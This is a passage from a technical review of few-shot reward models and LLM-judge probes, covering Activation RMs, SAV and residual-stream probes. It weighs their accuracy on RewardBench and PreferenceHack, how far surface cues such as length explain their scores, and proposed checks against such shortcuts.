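Chai and colleagues also gave Qwen smaller sets of labelled examples. Overall accuracy on RewardBench was 76.1% with 12 examples per split, 76.7% with 20, 76.0% with 40, 76.9% with 80 and 77.2% with 130. They conclude that accuracy grows with the number of examples. However, the test set isn't large enough to establish this. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

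$$\mathrm{SE}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With $a = 0.77$ and $n = 2{,}465$, the standard error is 0.85 percentage points, so a difference of 1.2 points between 12 and 130 labelled examples could easily be chance.

Because both scorers judged the same pairs, a more sensitive comparison is possible. Let $n_{10}$ be the number of pairs that only the first scorer gets right and $n_{01}$ the number that only the second gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then approximately

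$$\frac{\sqrt{n_{10} + n_{01}}}{n}$$

Using 130 examples instead of 12 added 29 correct pairs. This gain exceeds two standard errors only if exactly one of the two scorers is right on fewer than about 210 pairs ($n_{10} + n_{01}$), or 9% of the total. The preprint doesn't report these counts. By the same calculation, the Activation RM's lead of 66 pairs over the judge with eight examples exceeds two standard errors unless exactly one of them is right on more than 44% of pairs. For two scorers with these accuracies and completely independent errors, that figure would be about 37%, so chance in the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the lead.

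Neither calculation covers variation from the labelled examples or the random search for heads. Chai and colleagues report no repeated runs for the Activation RM, but the appendix tests with different numbers of demonstrations give an idea of how much its results can change. Qwen's examples in those tests came from a pool of 80, and its accuracy stayed below 76%, compared with 77.2% in the main results and 74.6% for the judge with eight examples.

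LLaVA's accuracy dropped between two and four demonstrations almost entirely because of Reasoning, where it fell from 69.0% to 60.5%. On Safety, it rose from 71.0% to 73.8%. Reasoning also accounts for most of LLaVA's gain over the plain judge, so the size of that gain depends heavily on how many demonstrations the developer chooses.

Still, 12 examples per split, or 48 in total, were enough for 101 of the 130 additional pairs that the Activation RM judged correctly. This is a strong result for a method meant to save labels, and it makes the comparison with the eight-example judge fairer, since the two then use similar numbers of labels. It also suggests that the model learns little from the labels about what separates good responses from bad ones, because a dozen examples can hardly cover the variety of mathematics and programming errors in the Reasoning split. The labels more plausibly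 help the model apply knowledge it already has.

### Fine-tuning and written reasoning

The obvious alternative is to fine-tune the model on the same small set of labels. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA for three passes over 130 examples and scored 73.6% on RewardBench. They describe the Activation RM as comparable to fine-tuning, although it scored 3.7 points higher in their results. They report only one LoRA configuration. Fine-tuning on small datasets is sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes, so other settings might do better.

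The preprint also gives an incorrect equal-weight average for LoRA over the four splits, 73.5% instead of 75.4% (the mean of 77.5%, 92.4%, 59.4% and 72.4%). Correcting it reduces the Activation RM's advantage on this measure from 3.7 points to 1.7. LoRA did better on Chat Hard, and the two were within about 2.5 points of each other on Safety and Chat. As with the judge, most of the Activation RM's advantage came from Reasoning.

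Asking Qwen to reason in writing before its verdict lowered the judge's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.2%, and voting over several such judgements gave 70.7%. The largest drop was on Chat Hard, from 58.6% to 51.2%. The effect on Activation RMs is less clear. Chai and colleagues state in their discussion of the experiment that written reasoning had little effect, but in their conclusion that it "enhances results". They give no accuracy for an Activation RM with written reasoning that could support either statement.

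### Other errors in the reported figures

GPT-4o's results on Multimodal RewardBench differ greatly between two papers. Yasunaga and colleagues measured 71.5% overall and 87.2% on visual question answering, while Chai and colleagues report 55.4% and 47.5% with a very similar judge prompt. A strong model is unlikely to do worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions about images, so an error such as a missing image or a mismatched label seems more likely than a real weakness. Qwen with the Activation RM beats GPT-4o by 14 points on Chai and colleagues' figures. If we use Yasunaga and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o and leave out Hateful Memes, GPT-4o scores 72.8% and Qwen is about 3.5 points behind.

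SAV's results have smaller inconsistencies. Its 90.2% on the Chat split with Qwen falls between 205 and 206 correct answers out of 228, so it can't come from a single run on the test set that the other methods used. It may be an average over several runs. Weighting SAV's accuracy on each split by the split's size gives an overall accuracy of 74.0% for Qwen (reported as 74.5%) and 65.5% for LLaVA (reported as 64.5%). These differences wouldn't change the ranking of SAV and the Activation RM.

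On Multimodal RewardBench, LLaVA's judge and Activation RM seem to have been tested on slightly larger sets than the other baselines. The Activation RM's 54.91% on Knowledge is impossible with 500 test pairs, but it fits 291 correct out of 530, the number left if 100 examples were set aside instead of 130. The judge and the Activation RM can still be compared with each other.

### New criteria

In all of these tests, the labelled examples and the test pairs come from the same split. A developer using an Activation RM this way must therefore know in advance whether a new pair belongs to Chat, Safety or Reasoning, while a conventional reward model scores pairs from all these categories. Chai and colleagues didn't test one scorer on all four splits, or a scorer from one split on another. SAV's weak transfer from harmful instructions to hallucinations suggests that accuracy would fall in such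 tests.

Taking the first 130 items instead of a random 130 may have made the test harder. RewardBench combines several older datasets, and if its files group items by source, the labelled examples may come from only one or two sources. The test pairs would then include kinds of problem missing from the labelled examples, and the gain on Reasoning would be stronger evidence of generalisation than the same gain on a random split. Results by source would show whether this happened.

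### Dedicated reward models and RewardBench 2

Few-shot scorers compete with models trained specifically for this task. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes several that are about the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, topped the RewardBench leaderboard when it came out. It was trained on 80,000 preference pairs, about 150 times the 520 labels that the Activation RM had for the four splits. Another, InternLM2-7B-Reward, was trained on more than 2.4 million. Models of this size can therefore do very well on RewardBench given enough data, so the Activation RM is mainly of interest where such data don't exist.

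High scores on RewardBench have also become less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them in training. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* still uses the benchmark but notes that it "rarely exposes" a scorer's insensitivity to small differences in content or its preference for a polished style.

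*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench that uses new prompts from people. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and their scores correlate strongly with performance in later use. It has 1,865 items in six subsets: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Papers on new reward models, such as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), now report results on it.

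Except in the subset for ties, each prompt has one good response and three worse ones, and the scorer has to rank the good one above all three. Guessing succeeds on 25% of prompts. A scorer that is right on 77% of pairs would succeed on $0.77^3 \approx 46\%$ of prompts if its errors were independent. Errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, which would raise this figure, but the new prompts are also harder.

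The preprint has no results on RewardBench 2, but a test on it could use the same split as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidelines for LLM judges. That paper leaves out the ties subset, uses 100 items from each of the other five subsets for development, and tests on the remaining 1,263. An Activation RM or SAV could use the 500 development items as labelled examples. Each item has one good response out of four, so this would also test whether the method can rank several candidates, which the pairs in the original RewardBench do not require.

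### Replications and newer models

No independent group appears to have replicated the Activation RM results or tried the method on a model released in 2026. Related techniques are still in use. *COMPASS* (2026) records every head's activation at the last token of a problem and finds the direction that separates problems the model solves from those it gets wrong. It then steers selected heads along this direction to improve the model's reasoning rather than to score answers.

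*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) comes closer to testing how an Activation RM works. It studies steering on NormBank, a dataset of social norms, using prompts where the model picks an answer by its identifier, such as a letter or number. One experiment follows Li and colleagues' procedure, using head activations from the final prompt token. With a Llama model, the best head's probe was 78.5% accurate on held-out data, but steering the selected heads brought no improvement. Three other models did respond to steering.

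The experiment then changed which identifier stood for which answer. Suppose that "1" means "acceptable" in the examples used to find the steering direction, but "2" means "acceptable" in the test. Steering towards "acceptable" should then favour "2" if it follows the meaning, or "1" if it follows the identifier. The results suggest that the effect follows the identifier more than the meaning. This may not apply to Activation RMs, because the experiment's steering vectors are differences between classes, whereas an Activation RM inserts one average for both. A developer could check by fitting an Activation RM to prompts that ask which response is better, and then asking which response is worse. If the inserted averages help the model judge quality, its answers should swap between "A" and "B" while its accuracy stays about the same.

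## Do the scorers read quality or surface cues?

In the safety split of Multimodal RewardBench, a scorer can get every pair right by looking for the word "unclear". Length, layout and tone are less obvious cues, but they can predict labels just as well. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark in which every rejected response has a surface feature that LLM judges tend to favour. Few-shot scorers do much better on it than plain judges, but a scorer could get the same results by penalising that feature without measuring quality.

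### PreferenceHack

PreferenceHack has six splits, each with 80 labelled pairs for fitting a scorer and 920 for testing it. Three of the splits contain only text. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the rejected responses:

- In the length split, the request is to summarise a Reddit post. The preferred response is a short summary by a person. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other one, with instructions to be verbose and repetitive and to add no new facts.
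- In the format split, the preferred response is the reply that a human labeller chose in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the reply that the labeller had rejected as an unhelpful list of three items.
- In the positivity split, the preferred response is an answer from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote that answer to flatter the reader and leave out anything useful.

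The table gives accuracy in percent. The row for reversed verdicts is simply 100 minus the judge's accuracy.

| Method | Qwen, length | Qwen, format | Qwen, positivity | LLaVA, length | LLaVA, format | LLaVA, positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without examples | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 | 14.5 | 44.9 | 59.2 |
| The same judge, verdicts reversed | 98.6 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 85.5 | 55.1 | 40.8 |
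| Judge with 8 examples in the prompt | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 | 23.2 | 37.5 | 57.2 |
| SAV | 73.5 | 65.8 | 93.8 | 45.8 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| Activation RM | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 |

GPT-4o without examples scored 3.9% on length, 48.0% on format and 92.4% on positivity. All the judges were instructed not to let length, style or tone influence them, so the instruction did little for accuracy on length. Eight examples in the prompt didn't help much either. The Activation RM raised Qwen's accuracy on length by 77 points, but LLaVA's only reached chance.

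The other three splits pair an image with a correct caption and an incorrect one, and apply the same three biases to the incorrect caption. With Qwen, the Activation RM scored 84.3% on length (18.8% for the judge), 75.5% on format (48.3%) and 91.8% on positivity (82.2%). With LLaVA, it scored 65.7% on length. These figures need checking, because most of them don't correspond to a whole number of pairs out of the 920 tested. For example, the judge's length score before rounding is 18.75%, which would be 172.5 pairs.

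### Shortcuts that would score highly

The preprint's main text describes the rejected responses as incorrect answers with a bias added. According to the appendix, however, GPT-4o-mini wrote the padded summaries directly from the posts, with no instruction to introduce errors. A repetitive summary of about five sentences may still cover more of the post than the short human-written one, so a judge that prefers it isn't obviously wrong. The length split therefore tests whether a scorer has learned the developer's preference for brevity more than whether it can recognise a bad summary.

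A scorer could do this by preferring the shorter response. Chai and colleagues don't report how well that rule works, but given GPT-4o-mini's instructions, it would probably be right nearly every time. Reversing the plain judge's verdicts is another simple solution, and a developer with 80 labelled pairs would immediately see the need for it. If the judge's errors were real choices rather than unreadable replies, this would give 98.6% with Qwen and 85.5% with LLaVA, both far better than the Activation RM. Reversing GPT-4o's verdicts would give 96.1%, so the claim that Activation RMs surpass GPT-4o on this split depends on giving labels only to the Activation RMs.

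LLaVA's 45.8% with SAV is as hard to explain as its 40.3% on the "unclear" pairs. As a judge, LLaVA chose the padded summary in 85.5% of pairs, so it can evidently distinguish the two responses. The judge's prompt asks for a short explanation before the verdict, so the information that distinguishes them may not reach the last prompt token in a form that SAV can use. But length is a simple property, which weakens this explanation, and an error in the experiment is also possible.

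GPT-4o-mini's style is another cue in all six splits, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every rejected response and none of the preferred ones. A scorer that recognised this style would do well on every split. This is a realistic concern, since at least one probe trained on preferences has learned to tell human authors from models.

A simple model shows why the labels can't rule out these shortcuts. Suppose a head's activation is

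$$h = y\,q + s\,c + e$$

where $y$ is +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, and $s$ is +1 for a short response and −1 for a long one. The vectors $q$ and $c$ are the directions in which the head represents quality and length, and $e$ is everything else. If the good response is short and the bad one long in a fraction $p$ of cases, with the reverse in the rest, the expected difference between the two centroids is

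$$\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}} = 2q + 2(2p - 1)\,c$$

When $p = 1$, this is $2(q + c)$, so length counts as much as quality. A head that represents only length ($q = 0$) then separates the classes perfectly, so it is an excellent choice for SAV. When $p = 0.5$, the length term disappears. More labels don't help if $p$ stays at 1, because every new example repeats the same association.

### Adapting to a known bias

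Chai and colleagues say the method is meant to adapt quickly, because new ways of exploiting a reward model keep appearing. With Qwen, it does adapt. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 68.3% even on format, where reversing the verdicts achieves little.

This correction only helps with biases that the developer has already found and can illustrate. Each PreferenceHack scorer learned from pairs with the same bias as its test pairs, so the results don't show how it would handle other biases. The correction could also introduce a new bias. A scorer that has learned to prefer short responses may reward a model for leaving out necessary details.

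Chai and colleagues also suggest that steering could make shallow exploits harder to find, because a model's internal state may reflect a better understanding than its output does. A developer could test this idea with PreferenceHack by fitting a scorer on each split and applying it to the other five, and then by adding pairs in which the longer response is better. The preprint reports neither test.

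The published abstract of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* also claims robustness to "spurious reward signals" but gives no figures. Averaging over examples reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a spurious signal that always accompanies the label. Showing robustness to such a signal would require a test set where its association with the label is absent or reversed.

### Fifty judges on adversarial LLMBar

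Mukherjee and Sitaram tested much more thoroughly for surface cues. They studied 64 open-weight evaluators, ranging from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, on 14 datasets. Their main experiments use 50 LLM judges from 21 model families. Their probes use the residual stream rather than the activations of individual heads, so the results apply only indirectly to head-based scorers.

LLMBar measures how well judges recognise a response that follows its instructions. In its adversarial part, the response that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on both orders of every pair, took the residual stream at the last token before the verdict, and combined the two orders so that position effects cancelled. They compressed the result to 48 numbers and fitted a logistic probe to the human labels, with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows averages over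 the 50 judges, except for the rule in the third row, which needs no judge.

| Method | Accuracy on adversarial LLMBar |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choose the shorter response | 79.9% |
| Residual-stream probe | 84.6% |
| The same probe without nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Averaging a judge's scores over both response orders usually improves its accuracy, but on LLMBar it lowered accuracy. Suppose a judge adds 2 points to whichever response comes first and 1 point to the longer one. It always chooses the first response, so with random order it is right half the time. Averaging cancels the 2 points but leaves the preference for length, so the judge always chooses the longer response. If the shorter one is always better, its accuracy falls from 50% to zero. A less extreme version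 of this probably happened on LLMBar.

The probe's 84.6% accuracy is well above the verdict's, but less than five points better than always choosing the shorter response. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore measured nine surface features of the responses, including length, position and formatting, and used linear regression to remove whatever these features could predict from the activations. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, leaving just over half of the probe's advantage over guessing. For all 50 judges, the probe still did better than with shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict scored 48.2%.

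This is the best evidence that activations can contain information about quality that the verdict doesn't reflect. The same judges reached a median of 89% on LLMBar's easier pairs, which suggests they can often recognise the better response when appearances aren't misleading. However, 68.6% is only an estimate of how much the activations reveal about quality. It may be too low, because regression also removes information about quality that correlates with length. Or it may be too high, because the activations can still contain nonlinear effects of length or cues outside the nine features, such as vocabulary.

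### When does a probe improve on the verdict?

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a way to predict where a probe will help. They train a classifier on response lengths alone and call its cross-validated accuracy on a benchmark the surface-confound score. The score requires some labels but no activations, so a developer can compute it before building a probe.

The table compares this score with the accuracy of the 50 judges on eight benchmarks, all in percent. It also includes a second, smaller probe that receives one number from each layer, the verdict the model would give if its computation stopped at that layer.

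| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Per-layer probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
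| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The per-layer probe's gain over the one-order verdict rises with the surface-confound score, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a similar correlation, 0.95, when they used scores from one run to predict the gains in another. But both runs used the same eight benchmarks, so this doesn't show that the relationship holds for new benchmarks.

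The correlation also doesn't show that the probe recovers information about quality. Suppose a probe had learned only length, so that its accuracy equalled the surface-confound score. Across benchmarks, its gain over the one-order verdict's accuracy would have a rank correlation of about 0.93 with that score, slightly higher than the real probe's. So when the score is high, a large gain may come from a shortcut. Removing the surface features gives stronger evidence that the probe reads quality.

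On RewardBench 2, the probe does worse than length alone. The nine surface features together predict the labels with 98% accuracy. Once those features are removed, the activations predict the labels only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels. An Activation RM or SAV tested on pairs made the same way could therefore score very highly by learning length.

On JudgeBench, where length is no help, the residual-stream probe reached 54.8% and the order-averaged verdict 54.5%. On HH-RLHF, where length is also no help, the probe was 2.7 points worse than the verdict. Activations evidently don't always hold a better judgement than the model expresses. On a hard question, they may contain no information about which response is right for a classifier to recover. Fine-tuning can help in some of these cases. With 256 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, LoRA fine-tuning raised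 the accuracy of four judges from 66.7% to 75.3%, while the per-layer probe lowered it to 59.2%. Neither improved on the verdict on JudgeBench.

A developer can also try to correct the judge through its prompt. When Mukherjee and Sitaram told six judges to ignore length and position, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. The per-layer probe, with 256 labels, reached 68.2%. Its entire advantage over the prompted judges came from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, where length predicts the label. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, the probe was slightly less accurate than the prompted judges.

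### Scoring one response against a rubric

A judge that rates one response at a time can't be influenced by the order of two responses or favour the longer one. Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that activations would offer no advantage over the judge's own score in this setting. They tested this with 80 human ratings from each of two Indian-language datasets, Samiksha and Pariksha. On Samiksha, the average correlation with the human ratings was −0.006 for the judges' scores and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the scores and −0.053 for the probe.

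The prediction was correct but is a weak test of the explanation. The judges' own scores were unrelated to the human ratings, so the models may have been unable to evaluate these responses. The probe would then have failed whether or not there were surface cues. With 80 ratings, a single judge's correlation has a standard error of about 0.11. A better test would use a rubric task on which the judges perform reasonably well.

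Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that Lai and colleagues found the opposite in 2025, when combining predictions from several layers improved agreement with human ratings of single responses. They suggest that activations help whenever the error arises in the final stage, where the model turns its evaluation into an answer. Surface bias and poorly calibrated rating probabilities would both cause such errors.

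A fitted scorer can still rely on surface cues in the single-response format, where the model never sees two responses together. If most of the good examples are short, their centroid can represent shortness.

### Removing position and length biases

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the judges to find where these biases arise. Disabling the attention heads that contributed most to position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Disabling heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others, by 51%.

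For length, they found a direction in the residual stream that represents it and removed that component. If $u$ is a unit vector in this direction, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

If the subspace has several directions, the same step removes each one. Measured length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter responses. The main results include a random control for the heads but not for the length direction, so they don't show how much an arbitrary edit of the same size would have changed.

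Removing length bias did not change the judges' agreement with human labels. The Activation RM might work by silencing heads that push the verdict the wrong way, but if silencing a length preference has no effect on accuracy, it can't by itself explain Qwen's rise from 1.4% to 78.4% on PreferenceHack. This comparison is indirect because the two studies used different data and different edits.

SAV could also mistakenly select a position head if the better response is in slot A in most of the labelled pairs.

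### Checks for a few-shot scorer

A developer should first measure how well simple rules predict the same labels. The surface-confound score does this for length but can miss other cues. In the safety split of Multimodal RewardBench, "unclear" and "rich" are both one word, so word count can't distinguish them. A classifier based on which words occur in each response would detect that cue, along with the "First" and "Second" that GPT-4o-mini was told to use in PreferenceHack's lists. Reversing the judge's verdict is another useful baseline. If the scorer does no better than these rules, its accuracy is not evidence that it measures quality.

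Five further checks cover different problems:

1. Score each pair in both orders and average the results. If accuracy falls, as it did on LLMBar, another bias has probably been hiding behind the position bias.

2. Balance the test set for length, with the better response shorter in half of the pairs and longer in the other half. The developer should report the two halves separately. A scorer that is right on 95% of the first half and 35% of the second has an average of 65%, but it is mostly following length. Balancing can be expensive. If the shorter response is better in 104 of 130 pairs, only 26 pairs go the other way, and a balanced set has just 52.

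3. Regress the activations on measured surface features and fit the scorer to what remains. The developer should estimate the regression on the training examples only and apply the same coefficients to the test examples. This control fails when a cue matches the label perfectly. In the simple model above, $p = 1$ makes $s$ equal to $y$, so removing length also removes quality. LLMBar permits the correction because about a fifth of its pairs break the rule that shorter is better, whereas PreferenceHack's length split probably has too few exceptions.

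4. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, as when checking for heads that score well by chance. Test accuracy well above 50% points to a leak between training and test data. This does not detect surface cues, because shuffling breaks their connection with the labels too.

5. Test the scorer on data from a different source, preferably with different authors and a different process for creating the worse responses. If length predicted quality in the labelled examples, it should not do so in the same direction here.

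The last check, testing a probe on a benchmark it wasn't trained on, is the hardest to pass. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, they recorded a change of −0.29. If this is relative to the judge's verdict, as in their other comparisons, the probe was right on fewer than 40% of pairs. A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so this result suggests that the probe had learned a cue that goes with better responses in LLMBar but worse ones in RewardBench 2. They also held out each of eight benchmarks in turn and trained a probe on the other seven. Only one of the eight probes beat the judge's verdict on the held-out benchmark.

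## Are attention heads at the last token the best place to read?

SAV and the Activation RM both use the outputs of individual attention heads at the final prompt token. A developer could instead use the whole residual stream, other tokens, or the heads' attention weights. Several studies have used these alternatives and matched or beaten the judge's own verdicts without examining any single head's output. Their results support reading internal states, but they don't show that individual head outputs are the best ones to read.

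### Probes on the residual stream

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. They showed each model two texts followed by a statement such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1", then repeated this with "Choice 2". Each time, they took the last layer's residual stream at the final token, which was "1" or "2". This is one position later than the usual final prompt token, because the prompt already contains a possible verdict.

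Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the vectors from the two runs, each minus its average over the dataset. Removing the averages cancels the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2", and subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of what the two prompts share. The supervised probe is a logistic regression on the result:

$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\phi_1 - \phi_2)\big)$$

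The unsupervised probe needs no labels for fitting. It uses the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. A developer still needs a few labels or some other clue to tell which end of that direction means "Choice 1 is better".

On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, the supervised and unsupervised probes both reached F1 scores of about 0.8 and beat prompting. Maiya and colleagues then tested the probes on six datasets covering text quality and common-sense reasoning. The unsupervised probes beat prompting with every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples usually did better still. With the three Gemma 2 models, they also beat LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

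However, probes trained with labels transferred less well to other datasets. Maiya and colleagues fitted probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five. The average F1 score over these 30 tests was 0.73 for supervised probes and 0.83 for unsupervised ones. The unsupervised probes found similar directions in most datasets, while the supervised probes' directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. A developer with 40 labels and thousands of unlabelled pairs might therefore do better to find the direction without labels and use the labels only to check it. One risk is that the main direction may just represent the verdict the model is about to give, including its biases.

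*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies LLM judges that rate one response at a time. Their written ratings from 1 to 10 cluster near the top of the scale, so many responses tie. The paper compares these ratings with three scores that need no generated text. The first is a probability-weighted rating, the sum of each number on the scale multiplied by the model's probability of writing it. The second is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is good. The third comes from a probe on the residual stream at the position where the model would begin its rating.

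The table gives pairwise accuracy, in percent, averaged over ten benchmarks. Ties in written ratings were broken at random. One set of probes was trained on preferences labelled by GPT-4. The other was trained without human or GPT-4 labels, by counting responses from strong models as good and those from weaker models as bad.

| Score | Phi-4, 14B | Qwen3, 14B | Prometheus 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
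| Written rating, 1 to 10 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| Probability-weighted rating | 80 | 64 | 0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 76 | 78 | 7 |
| Probe, GPT-4's preferences | 80 | 78 | 73 |
| Probe, strong and weak models | 79 | 78 | 73 |

The two probability scores failed on Prometheus, a model fine-tuned as a judge, because it did not follow the prompts they rely on, but the probe still worked. With Phi-4 and Qwen3, the probe only matched the better of the two scores. A probe is therefore most useful when a model's answer tokens poorly reflect its evaluation. A developer should try more than one probability score before concluding that this is the case.

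(The probes' results on single benchmarks are less reliable than the averages. Qwen3's probe appears to score 90% on JudgeBench, but written ratings from 1 to 5 also appear to score 82% there, compared with 61% for ratings from 1 to 10. The columns for these rows are probably in the wrong order.)

The probes were worse at matching the size of ratings. Phi-4's probe had an average correlation of 0.46 or 0.47 with human and GPT-4 ratings, compared with 0.59 for Phi-4's written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good and bad labels pushes the probe's scores towards the extremes. In a test that ranked answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, the probe trained on GPT-4's preferences agreed slightly better with a GPT-5 model's rankings than written ratings did. For Phi-4, the rank correlations were 0.43 for the probe and 0.38 for written ratings.

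### Single heads or the whole residual stream?

The residual stream is a sum, so we can write out exactly what a probe on it includes. At the last token, after the final layer,

$$x = x_0 + \sum_m W_m h^m + \sum_\ell f_\ell$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, the first sum covers every head in every layer, and $f_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$'s feed-forward network. A linear probe $w$ then gives

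$$w \cdot x = w \cdot x_0 + \sum_m \left(W_m^{\top} w\right) \cdot h^m + \sum_\ell w \cdot f_\ell$$

A probe on the residual stream thus gives weights to every head, but those weights can't vary independently. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the probe's 3,584 weights determine all 100,352 weights on the head activations. In a probe on the heads, each of the 100,352 weights can vary independently, but the feed-forward terms are left out.

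With few labels, the small size of each head is an advantage. Suppose that a vector has $D$ independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages for good and bad responses are a distance $\delta$ apart. With $n$ labelled examples per class, a nearest-centroid classifier that uses ordinary distance has an expected accuracy on new examples of roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2D/n}}\right)$$

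The term $2D/n$ comes from errors in the centroids, which add up across all $D$ dimensions. The table shows the result for $\delta = 2$, where a classifier that knew the true centroids would be right 84% of the time.

| Labelled examples per class | One head (128 dimensions) | Residual stream (3,584 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 54% |
| 500 | 83% | 68% |
| 2,500 | 84% | 78% |

With 20 examples per class, the two class averages would have to be more than twice as far apart in the residual stream as in a single head for the stream to work as well. They may well be, because the stream combines the contributions of many heads. Real activations also vary mostly along far fewer directions than the stream has dimensions, and a developer can compress the stream before fitting, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did, to 48 numbers. But the calculation shows why success with 5,000 labels, as in Maiya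 and colleagues' experiments, doesn't guarantee success with 40.

Using heads instead of layers reduces the error in each centroid but increases the risk of choosing the wrong features, because there are more of them to choose from. Among 784 uninformative heads, about one would reach 75% accuracy on 40 new examples by luck, compared with an expected 0.03 among the residual streams of 28 uninformative layers.

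On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found that a probe on their best head was only about a point less accurate than a probe on all heads, which suggests that a single head can sometimes hold most of the available information. They did not compare the single-head probe with a probe on the residual stream.

For steering, the evidence for heads is stronger. Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which combine ten selected heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy far more than the average of the whole residual stream did. Heads also have a known location, so a developer can look up which tokens a head attends to, disable the head, and check whether the verdict changes. A developer can also remove a direction from the residual stream, but can't tell from the direction alone which component wrote it.

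### What do feed-forward networks add?

Head activations at the last token can't include the output of the final feed-forward network, because it comes after all the heads. Whether this matters depends on what that network contributes. *reward-lens* splits the scores of two trained reward models into the terms of the sum above, using the reward head as $w$. It treats all the heads in a layer as one component, which gives 65 components for a model with 32 layers. The final feed-forward network was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 response pairs, for both models and for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

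A second test conflicts with this apparently strong evidence against relying on heads. It replaced a component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one and measured the change in reward. For Skywork-Reward on a helpfulness pair, replacing the output of the late feed-forward networks had almost no effect, while replacing that of the first layer's feed-forward network changed the reward by 30 points. On a correctness pair, the largest effects came from the attention in layers 11, 9 and 14. Averaged over three criteria, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing its output was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM, the other reward model.

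*reward-lens* attributes the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that other components make up for the one that changes. But no later layer can compensate for a change in the last one. The final network may instead add about the same amount to the reward of both responses, in which case its contribution is large but doesn't help to rank them. The first layer has large effects because the test replaced outputs at every token, so changing that layer comes close to replacing the response itself.

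The replacement tests used only one pair per criterion, and both models had been trained as reward models, so the results can't settle how much a frozen judge's feed-forward networks add to its heads. Feldhus and colleagues found that the shared part of a judge's evaluation consists mostly of feed-forward networks. Their finding is more relevant, although it concerns the verdict.

### Which layer?

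*reward-lens* also measures how early the difference between two responses appears. It applies the reward head to the residual stream after each layer and finds where the difference first reaches half its final value. For Skywork-Reward, this happened about 90% of the way through the network. For ArmoRM, it happened between 64% and 78%, depending on the criterion.

These figures show only at which layer the difference lines up with the direction that the reward head uses at the end. A new probe fitted to a middle layer could still find information about quality along another direction. Training a reward model also pushes the network to place the score in the last layer, and a frozen judge has had no such training.

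Middle layers may also suit a scorer better. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the best head was in layer 14 of 32, and Feldhus and colleagues found that late heads often worked for only one answer format. But Maiya and colleagues got good results from the last layer alone, and Lai and colleagues got good results by combining several layers. SAV ranks heads from all layers, so it doesn't require choosing a layer in advance, but this also gives it many candidates.

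### The last token or the whole response?

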